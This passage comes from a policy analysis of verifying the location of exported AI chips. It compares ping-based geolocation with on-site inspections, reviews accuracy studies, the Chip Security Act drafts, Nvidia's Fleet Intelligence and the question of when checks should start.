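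GeoComply is right if the strict limit is used. But that limit produces very large circles, because ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light in a straight cable. Microsoft's data centers in Seoul and Busan are about 325 km apart, and a typical round trip between them takes 10 ms, according to the blog post. The formula converts that time to a distance of 1,000 km at fiber speed and 1,500 km at the strict limit.

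Designers therefore prefer to calibrate the conversion from delay to distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a scheme in which the landmarks first ping each other. The distances between them are known, so the system can fit a curve of the farthest distance that normally goes with each delay, set so that about 95 percent of the measurements fall below it. On a network like Korea's, a calibrated system might convert a 10 ms delay to a maximum distance of 400 km instead of 1,000 km. An owner with a private cable could then keep a chip 1,000 km away and make it appear to be within 400 km.

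Calibration also makes accidental errors more likely. If one measurement in 20 lies beyond the curve, and ten landmarks make independent measurements, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one wrongly excludes the chip's true position. The system therefore needs a method that tolerates some bad readings, instead of simply taking the area where all the circles overlap.

The blog post suggests another way to deal with congestion. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the chip's address, then a challenge that needs a signature. Both should meet the same traffic, so their response times should differ only by the time the chip takes to sign. A larger difference would mean that the computer at that address is forwarding the challenge to a chip somewhere else. The post acknowledges that an owner could hide this by slowing down the ordinary pings as well, and proposes comparing them with pings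 to other machines on the same network.

### How several landmarks narrow the area

With one landmark, a chip can be anywhere in a circle around it. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies in 4 ms to each of two landmarks about 600 km apart, one in Singapore and one in Penang, on Malaysia's northwest coast. At fiber speed, each reply places the chip within a circle of radius 400 km around the landmark. The circles overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 530 km long, which has roughly a seventh of the area of either circle and still includes part of Sumatra. A 0.8 ms reply to a third landmark in Kuala Lumpur would place the chip within 80 km of the city, and the other two replies would then add little.

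The nearest landmark usually does the most to narrow down the chip's location, and the distant ones mainly help catch errors. In the outline, the first landmark passes the chip's address only to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location. Each of them then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, which network traffic delayed least. If the result looks suspicious, the system repeats the check over hours or days before it flags the chip.

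### Where to put the landmarks, and who runs them

In the Korean figures, the calculated distance was about three times the real one. If Vietnamese networks performed the same way, a landmark would have to be within roughly 45 km of a chip in Hanoi to rule out China at fiber speed. A chip in Malaysia could be several hundred kilometers from its landmark and still pass easily.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends concentrating landmarks in places that legally receive many chips and near the borders of restricted countries. In countries with less developed networks, providers may route domestic traffic through a foreign hub, so signals between two machines in the same city can travel hundreds of kilometers. The paper therefore recommends placing landmarks in data centers that connect directly to the chip owner's internet provider.

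According to research cited by AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and a system aimed only at smuggling routes could use fewer. Operators could rent space on existing servers to keep down the cost of setting up the network.

The landmarks have to be where their operators say they are. GeoComply would have them ping each other continually, so that if one had moved or reported false times, its measurements wouldn't match the others. Researchers have also designed ways to combine the results so that a minority of dishonest landmarks can't change the answer. The best-known example in this debate is *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, which the outline takes as its model.

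Avellar assigns the landmark network to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the better case, because a company checking its own customers has the same reason to find nothing whether it runs remote checks or sends inspectors. CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. The formula gives a chip's distance from a landmark, which reveals a diversion only if somebody knows where the chip should be.

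### Tests on real chips

Advocates most often cite a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported in 2025 that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which lets customers run programs on Google's computers. The test showed that the method works on a chip already on the market and that rented landmarks are enough for a trial. It showed little about accuracy. Neither Transformer nor Avellar, who calls the prototype "rudimentary", gives a figure for how closely it located the chips. Google also carries much of its traffic over its own private network, and according to the outline, such connections can distort the timing.

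Alpay and Alpay published much more detail in June 2026. They rented GPUs in commercial data centers and tested whether a customer could verify the provider's claimed location. For a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data center chips, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices whose hosts register their positions. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one recorded a time impossibly short for its registered position, almost certainly because the registration was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data center. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the machine could be at most 79 km from it.

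The same method did less well on an older V100, which it placed within 270 km of its declared site. The nearest usable device was farther away, and its circle had a radius of 298 km. An earlier trial on a server in Sofia timed signals to 30 fixed points around the world, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The trial also tested 11 false locations. The timings ruled out nine cities, most on other continents, but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. All these results use the same formula and assumed signal speed. The large differences come mainly from how near the closest landmark was and how directly the signals traveled.

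The tests leave a gap for export controls because the timed reply came from the network port of the computer that held the GPU, and the GPU did not sign it. The timing shows only where the computer was. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, from tiny differences in how fast its parts reach its memory, and stored both results in one tamper-evident record. A dishonest owner could put the computer that replies in one country and the GPU in another, which a timed reply signed by the GPU would reveal.

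Tee and Happel doubt that the stored key is safe, because Nvidia did not design its attestation system to resist an owner who has physical access to the chip and a well-equipped laboratory. With a copy of the key, a computer in Malaysia could sign for a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by its physical irregularities instead. In their test, parts of the GPU race each other to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from one chip to the next. Changing the challenge changes the race, so old results can't be reused.

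In 480 runs of the test on 24 rented H200 GPUs, a single run matched the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time. That is a good result for 24 chips, but a real system would have to tell hundreds of thousands apart, after years of use and at different temperatures.

The test is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, thousands of times longer than the delays a location check has to measure. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 ms, the calculated distance would shift by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The researchers recognize that an owner could hide a move in such variation, or speed up the chip to gain time, and they did not try to locate any of the 24 chips. For now, the stored key is more practical for timing, even if a laboratory could extract it.

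### How accurate the method is

The accuracy figures in the policy debate are hard to compare because some give the size of a circle and others give the distance between an estimate and the true position. The table lists the main figures.

| Source | Where or what | Landmarks | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Alpay | B200 GPU server | 168 | within 44 km of claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay | V100 GPU server | 167 | within 270 km of claimed site |
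| Kohls and Diaz (2022) | computers in Europe | 80 | median error under 100 km |
| *BFT-PoLoc* | mainly the United States | 450 | within 100 km for much of the area |
| CAIS Action Fund | AI chips in general | none given | within about 80 km (50 miles) |

The 50-mile figure comes from *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which cites no measurement for it. The figure is plausible as a good result, since a 50-mile radius corresponds to a reply in 0.8 ms, almost exactly what the nearest device recorded for the B200. But the V100 result shows that a regulator can't count on that precision everywhere. A 20-mile radius would require a reply in about a third of a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be in or very near the same city as the chip. With a landmark that close, precision should be very high, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled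 Guarantees for AI Compute*.

The figures of 100 km have better support, but Kohls and Diaz's is a median, so half of their estimates had larger errors. Both studies were also done in places with dense networks and many landmarks, and neither located AI chips. IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for such methods, depending on the technique and the conditions. Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, also times replies. A company official quoted in The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) promised only that it would be about as accurate as other internet-based services.

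How much a location error matters depends on the country. An error of 270 km would be harmless for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, because everywhere within that distance is in Malaysia, Indonesia or the sea between them. For a chip in Hanoi, the same error would make it unclear whether the chip had crossed into China.

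## What the law and Nvidia now require

A location error of 270 km around Kuala Lumpur is tolerable if a regulator only has to establish that a chip isn't in China. The recent versions of the Chip Security Act set roughly that test. As of December 9, 2026, the act was not law, but Congress was preparing to vote on it as part of the annual defense bill. Nvidia had already announced on November 30 that it would itself require neoclouds outside the United States to run its location software.

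### How the Chip Security Act came to accept inspections

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US House of Representatives in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require every controlled AI chip to have a security mechanism that could verify its location. The bill did not list acceptable methods, but exporters had to have chips "outfitted with" the mechanism before shipping them. An inspection after shipment would not easily fit that wording, so the original bill came close to making remote checks compulsory.

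Its supporters argued that BIS could not cope without such checks. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, pointed to the $1 billion in chips that reportedly reached China in three months. It also cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China.

The requirement loosened over the following year. In July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) changed the deadline from 180 days to one year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by". An amendment Huizenga filed in August (US House of Representatives, 2025) kept the one-year deadline but still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification".

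The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered similar text as an amendment to the defense bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares the three main versions.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
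|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | one year | one year |
| What the mechanism must verify | the chip's location | whether the chip has gone to a country of concern | whether the chip has gone to a country of concern |
| On-site audits listed as a method | no | yes | yes |
| Reports to BIS | when a license holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | whenever a check can't rule out diversion | left to Commerce |
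| Stronger mechanisms later | compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | left to Commerce | left to Commerce |

In the committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, the list of security mechanisms begins with "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Ping-based location verification is another item on the same list. The June amendment has four items:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
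- periodic written statements by a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce judges able to show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The law requires only "a" mechanism for each chip and joins the last two items with "or," so any one of the four can satisfy it. Commerce could let exporters rely on pings alone or visits alone. It could also require pings with visits as a follow-up, since the fourth item allows combinations. The June text lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce might, for instance, demand pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept a written statement from a large American one that runs its own data center there. To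 use that option, the American company would have to certify that it controls, operates, repairs and disposes of the chips itself. The statement is a legal promise, unrelated to the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs.

### What a check would have to show

The March and June texts also changed the requirement for a mechanism, which must now enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines these destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia, and any others that Commerce adds. This test is easier to meet than confirming that a chip is in its approved location, and the 4 ms reply in the earlier Singapore example would meet it.

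The easier test suits ping-based checks, but it covers less than the original bill did. Under the May 2025 bill, license holders had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to a different user, wherever that user was. The newer requirement doesn't cover a chip that stays in Singapore under the control of a Chinese intermediary. Commerce could still look for such cases, because the June text lets it verify who owns an exported chip and record each chip's location and current user, but it doesn't have to keep that record. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, and she is right, because no check can reveal a wrong holder without it.

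The treatment of silent chips matters more for the replacement proposal. Under the committee's text, companies would have to notify BIS whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That rule would clearly cover a chip that stopped responding. The May 2025 bill might not have, because it required license holders to report only credible information, and silence alone may not qualify. The June amendment weakened the rule by changing one word, so that Commerce's final regulation "may" include the reporting requirement. If Commerce left it out, a company could check all its chips remotely without telling BIS which ones had not responded.

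The terms for inspections are also loose. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because it does not require random or short-notice visits, and a buyer who expects an auditor can move incriminating goods first. The texts set no interval between audits or pings and no deadline counted from shipment, so a company could comply with one visit a year.

Commerce has further ways to soften the requirement. In the June text, the mechanisms must follow the recommendations that Commerce itself sends to Congress, whereas the committee's version said "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce can also waive the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers cannot deal with competing foreign chips. For a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

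The act would add little to BIS's staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require 10 more full-time employees and $12 million through 2031. These employees would write regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no staff to make visits or run landmark servers, so companies would carry out most of the checks.

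### The defense bill of December 2026

Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, and lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In mid-July 2026, the Senate's version was due to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. But the defense bill faced opposition for unrelated reasons. Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

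Support for the chip measures grew in the autumn. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on December 3, the day Huang testified before the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, House Republicans released the negotiated text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

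The US defense bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg article, names the Chip Security Act as part of the bill. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and would then go to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). At that point neither chamber had passed the negotiated text, though Bloomberg expected Congress to approve it within days.

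The first news reports on the text did not give the act's deadlines or permitted methods. The June amendment is a useful guide to both, but negotiators may have changed it. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened another chip measure, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

If the bill keeps the June timetable and the president signs it in late December, Commerce would have to report to Congress on its chosen mechanisms by July 2027 (within 210 days) and propose regulations by September (within 270 days). It would have to issue the final rule and put the requirement into effect by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might take until about the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to impose them.

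### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's requirement could take effect long before that. In December 2025, Nvidia offered its Fleet Intelligence service as an optional tool for data center operators to monitor power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, software settings and hardware errors. This information is useful to operators whatever the export rules require, because a chip that overheats runs more slowly and a cluster with mismatched software can fail in ways that are hard to trace. The service is also free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). But a smuggler gains too little from it to justify the risk of detection.

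To join, the operator installs a small program called a host agent on each server. The agent reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where Nvidia's attestation service can verify each GPU and its built-in software. But attestation works only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide by the software vendor Saturn Cloud. Fleet Intelligence also covers the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but without attestation.

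For a Hopper chip, then, software on a server that the owner controls provides the evidence of which chip is responding. The agent's code is open source, so customers can check what it sends, but a dishonest owner could also use it to write a version that reports a chip's serial number from Malaysia while the chip is in Shenzhen. The H100 demonstration described earlier suggests that the weakness is in the service, not the chip, so Nvidia might be able to fix it with new software.

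Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, the service displays only machines that an operator has enrolled and that run the agent. A server that the operator never enrolls doesn't appear as missing. To notice it, somebody would have to compare the enrolled chips with Nvidia's sales records, which may end with a distributor.

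### From optional to required

At first, operators could decline Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service without consequence. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia later had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In its statement of November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It also said the service already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, compared with the at least 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

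As a cloud company, Megaspeed would probably have had to comply. It is less clear whether the requirement would have applied to the pass-through company and brokers in the Supermicro case, or whether it covers the universities and small intermediaries that Kondi found in trade records. A smuggler could try to avoid the software by setting up a company that claims not to be a neocloud.

Nvidia's statement left out several details that would determine how much the requirement achieves. In it, Nvidia did not give a start date, define a neocloud, set a deadline for enrolling new chips or specify whether customers must enroll chips they already own. It also did not explain what happens if a customer refuses or an enrolled chip stops reporting. Nvidia could stop supplying such a customer, but that would do little to deter a shell company that has already received its chips.

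Nvidia described the tool as one that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". On that description, the customer gathers the evidence and shows it to BIS. An officer preparing a visit could use the record to choose which racks to examine, but in the statement Nvidia does not offer BIS its own access to the data or promise to report chips that send none. For now, Nvidia and its customers run the system, and the choice of who runs it also affects its cost.

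Nvidia will also keep visiting customers, but it did not say whether a failed remote check will trigger a visit. Triggering visits this way would combine the two programs into a remote-first system.

### The remote access rule

Locating a chip does not reveal who is using it. A company in Shenzhen can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every chip will pass a location check because none has moved. The Commerce Department addressed this kind of access with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Martin reports that the rule covers GPU servers in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

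Nvidia plans to apply the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give Commerce clear authority for it. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the December defense bill would make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips.

The rule makes a location check alone less sufficient. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips can also ask for customer contracts and usage records, which a ping can't collect, although a cloud company may keep them in another country. Fleet Intelligence records each GPU's workload, which might show that a supposedly idle cluster is busy but doesn't identify the customer.

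### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed mandating technology that it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection had some merit in May 2025, when the bill would have required location verification on every controlled chip within 180 days. In that time, chip makers would have had to adapt their firmware, set up landmarks and persuade customers to let the signals through their firewalls.

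It has less force now because the newer texts allow a year and accept inspections instead, and the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require any physical change to a chip. Some evidence also suggests that Nvidia never shared the association's view of the technology. According to a November 2026 summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that the company had privately told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the act's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. An account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require some of its customers to use location software, which it is unlikely to have done if the software did not work.

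The 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence show that the software can feasibly run on a large number of machines whose owners agreed to install it. They are little evidence of how well it works against owners who want to deceive it, and Nvidia has not published a trial in which someone tried. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable and would be ineffective at scale. Their reliability depends partly on whether determined smugglers can defeat them, so the industry's objection gives Congress a reason to test the method against adversaries before making it the only verification method.

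### Would it make chips less secure?

The center worries mainly about security. It compares the act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s, which had a backdoor that let the authorities listen in. The government repeatedly assured the public that the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T exposed a design flaw that let others use the backdoor. Only one commercial phone ever contained the chip.

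Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when some policymakers were suggesting kill switches for exported chips. It wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

These fears had some basis in the original bill, which directed Commerce to study ways of modifying the functions of illegally acquired chips, as well as "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing. The June amendment mentions neither. It adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce might still have other powers to impose such features.

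Clipper is also a poor comparison for a location check. It was built so that an outsider could read private messages, which is why its flaw was dangerous. An attacker who broke a ping-based check could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, which would hurt export enforcement but would not expose the owner's data or stop the machine. Fleet Intelligence can't switch a chip off either, even one that Nvidia finds in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

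A narrower version of the objection still holds. Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a location check needs, and its agent runs on servers that may hold a customer's most valuable models. A flaw in the agent could let an attacker into those servers, and a breach of Nvidia's cloud service could reveal how many chips each customer has and how heavily it uses them. Both risks come from combining a location check with a general monitoring service. A tool that only signed challenges would expose far less, though operators would have less reason to install it voluntarily.

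### Would foreign buyers still trust American chips?

Buyers may turn away from American chips if they believe Washington can watch them. In an early example in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Huizenga had introduced the bill about two months earlier, but no law yet required tracking, so leaving location checks out of the H20 had not protected Nvidia from suspicion. China also had reason to discourage purchases because it wants domestic companies to buy Chinese chips.

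The more important buyers for this debate are in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which can buy the chips legally and could also consider other suppliers. To offer them something in return, the act's sponsors wrote in the May 2025 bill that better security could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to include any recommendations for such flexibility in its report to Congress, and explain how the rules apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict data transfers. These recommendations would not guarantee easier access, and buyers would be monitored from the start while they waited to see whether it came.

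Returning to inspections would still subject buyers to scrutiny. In a post-shipment verification, an American official enters the building with a camera, often after talks between two governments. A ping needs only a small opening in the firewall, so some buyers will prefer it. A military contractor or a bank that keeps its servers off the internet may well prefer the visit. The newer versions of the act allow both.

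## Timing: what can be known within a month of shipment

A chip can answer a remote location check only when it is running and connected, and for several weeks after shipment it is neither. If a buyer such as a bank keeps its servers offline, its chips will never answer. Supporters of remote checks stress their speed. AI Frontiers, for example, argues that an early signal of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and choose better targets. That is right for chips that are already running and connected, but remote checks can't provide this signal for much of the first month after shipment.

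### From the factory to the first reply

A GPU usually makes at least two trips, first to the company that builds it into a server and then, inside the server, to the buyer. If the month starts when the GPU leaves the chip factory, much of that month could pass while the server is being built. It is more useful to start counting on the day the finished server leaves for its foreign buyer.

| Stage | Can the chip reply to a landmark? | What could an inspector see? |
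|---|---|---|
| Server assembly | only during factory tests | machines and serial numbers |
| Transit and customs | no | sealed crates |
| Storage | no | sealed crates, or machines if someone opens them |
| Installation | no | machines in racks |
| Power-on without an outside connection | no | running machines and their GPUs' serial numbers |
| First network contact | yes | the same |

There are few public figures on how long these stages last, and the times vary widely. Air freight takes days, and sea freight can take weeks. Customs may clear a crate in an afternoon or hold it over a missing document. The wait at the buyer's data center can be longer, because it can't run the servers until it has the racks, cooling and electricity for them.

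In an invented example, a server leaves Taiwan on day 0, clears Malaysian customs on day 6 and goes into a warehouse while electricians finish the data hall. The buyer installs it on day 33 and connects it on day 35. On day 30 it is still in its crate, in the right country and with the right company, but no remote check can confirm any of that. Avellar acknowledges that timing checks offer "limited visibility" during shipping and warehousing. Semiconductor Engineering lists pings among the ways to locate a chip at any moment between manufacturing and its destination, which overstates what they can do.

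Once the server is online, the check should take seconds, even with several landmarks. In the design described in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the chip starts by opening an encrypted connection to a landmark, so the owner must have at least one landmark's address. Twenty pings of 4 ms each then take less than a tenth of a second.

A suspicious result takes longer to resolve. The system repeats the measurements over hours or days, and analysts may then trace the signals' route, compare it with databases of network connections and question the internet provider. A chip that first connects on day 29 can still pass on time, but if its result is suspicious, the month will probably end before analysts can resolve it.

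Chips in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks, never reach the last stage in the table, so waiting beyond the first month doesn't make a remote check any faster. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, points to on-site audits as the option that protects these data centers.

### How soon an inspector can arrive

An on-site inspection doesn't require the chips to have power. In a warehouse, an inspector can count crates, compare their labels with the seller's list and have a few opened to check that the right machines are inside. But first somebody has to choose the shipment, contact the buyer, get consent and travel there.

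The evidence on how long on-site inspections take is indirect. BIS's policy gives a host government 60 days from the request before the buyer faces any penalty, so BIS evidently expects some visits to take more than a month to arrange. Much of the delay comes before the request, since some BIS specialists were choosing among shipments at least a year old. Nvidia gave no deadline for its own visits when it announced they would continue. The private auditors IAPS proposes might reach a warehouse sooner than BIS officers.

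A visit within 30 days is plausible if the buyer is willing and an officer works nearby, but nobody has shown that visits usually happen that quickly. Arranging access also removes the element of surprise, which Rehman points out is basic to nuclear inspections. A video call avoids the travel and could show the crates within days, though it is easier to stage than a visit.

The speed premise, that a remote check establishes a chip's location within the month more often than a visit does, is probably true. Leaving AI chips idle is expensive, so many buyers will connect them as soon as they can, while BIS seldom visits anyone that quickly. But this advantage depends on buyers installing their chips promptly. A remote check can't begin while a chip is still in its crate, so even a slow visit would be faster.

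### When the month should begin

A regulator could start the month at shipment, delivery or first power-on. Each choice gives a smuggler something different to delay.

| Start of the month | What a smuggler can delay | What an honest buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | the reply, by blaming freight, customs or storage | connect the chip within 30 days of dispatch, or show the crate |
| Delivery | the recorded delivery date, through resales or false paperwork | connect the chip within 30 days of arrival, or show the crate |
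| First power-on | the start of the month, indefinitely | let the chip reply once it is running |

The shipment date is the hardest to falsify because the seller and the carrier both record it. Counting from that date is also the harshest option for buyers, who would be held responsible for delays such as a slow ship or a late building permit.

Counting the month from delivery is fairer to a buyer whose chips get stuck in customs. But the buyer or a freight company usually supplies the proof of delivery, and a chip that passes through a distributor and a reseller has more than one delivery date. If each resale restarted the month, a smuggler could keep postponing the deadline by reselling the chips through shell companies.

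Starting the month when a chip is first powered on would be easiest for honest buyers, but it would be nearly useless against smugglers. Server makers power on machines to test them, so the rule would have to count from the first power-on at the buyer's site. The only outside evidence of that is a message from the chip, so a smuggler could block the message with a firewall and run the chip in Shenzhen for years without starting the month.

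The date of the export license would be worse still, because a license doesn't show that anything has moved. According to records that a House committee released in late 2026, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese buyers in the six months to May 2026. Crawford (2026) notes in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* that nobody has published a count of how many arrived.

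Shipment is therefore the best starting point for the one-month deadline, provided that a buyer who isn't ready for a remote check by day 30 can comply another way, most obviously by showing the crates to an inspector. If remote checks fully replaced inspections, the regulator would have to either penalize buyers who are slow to build or accept their explanations unchecked.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

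Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026 (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). That is more than the 466,000 chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in two years.

This stock is not itself evidence of smuggling. By May 2026 the US government had approved Nvidia's sale of H200s to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government is holding the chips back because it doesn't want the country's AI industry to depend on American technology. It has let some in, and several large internet companies have each received about 10,000.

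Remote checks can't help while the chips are in storage. The month has probably already ended for many of them if it starts at shipment, but it hasn't begun if it starts at delivery to the Chinese customer or at first power-on. For most of the stock, it may not begin for a long time. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. A system that flagged every chip with no reply after 30 days could flag hundreds of thousands in this case, nearly all of them chips whose owners are waiting for a permit.

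But ignoring the stock would also be risky, because a few thousand chips could leave a pile of 600,000 without a noticeable change in its size. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, though they didn't say how many. Those shipments might have broken Chinese import limits, American license terms or both. The incentive is large, since by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

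An inspector could detect such a loss without counting every chip. If the chips are in eight-GPU servers, there are 75,000 servers. The inspector would pick 300 serial numbers at random from the sellers' records and ask the warehouses to produce those servers. If 1 percent of all the servers (750 servers, or 6,000 chips) were missing, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. BIS would need the sellers' lists, access to every warehouse and the cooperation of the Hong Kong authorities. It already approves verifications in Hong Kong, so the idea is plausible.

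Powering up the chips for a remote check would not establish whether they are in Hong Kong or mainland China either. A landmark in central Hong Kong would be less than 30 km from Shenzhen, so it would need to receive a reply within about 0.3 ms to rule out the mainland, assuming the signal travels at fiber speed.

### Why one early check is not enough

Suppose a chip replies from Kuala Lumpur on day 20 and leaves for Shenzhen on day 40. It correctly passes the one-month check. A smuggler can wait until the check is over, and a cloud company that starts honestly may divert its chips later if it needs cash. Pings have a clear advantage on repeatability, one of CSET's criteria, because a second ping takes seconds while a second visit takes as much work as the first.

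If checks come every T days and a chip is equally likely to be moved at any time between two of them, the next check comes on average T/2 days after the move. With monthly checks, that is 15 days.

This assumes that the next check catches the move. If each check has only a probability p of catching it, and the checks are independent, the average delay is:

average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Time between checks | Average delay if every check succeeds | Average delay if half succeed |
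|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 365 days | about 183 days | about 548 days |

Checking more often can make up for using a less reliable check. A weekly ping that catches 30 percent of moves would find a diverted chip after about 20 days on average, compared with about 223 days for a yearly visit that catches 90 percent.

The formula can overstate how well repeated pings work, because their failures may not be independent. Network traffic varies from week to week, so a later ping may succeed where an earlier one failed. But a smuggler who has extracted a chip's key can defeat every ping, so repeating them doesn't help in that case.

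Smugglers also choose when to move chips. If they know that checks come every 30 days, they can move a chip the day after one and have 29 days before the next. If checks are instead random, with a 1 in 30 chance on any given day, there is about a 21 percent chance of one within a week of the move, whenever the smuggler makes it. A landmark can run checks on random dates at no extra cost, but an inspector who needs consent usually can't.

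These calculations do not apply to a chip that has never made contact. If a shell company forwards the chips soon after they arrive, they may first be powered on in China, where their owner has no reason to let them reply to a location check.

### Trackers in the crates

A separate device packed in the box can track a chip before it has power. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they considered likely to go to China. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, this is done only for selected shipments under investigation. Reuters could not establish how common the practice is or which agencies take part, but named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possibilities.

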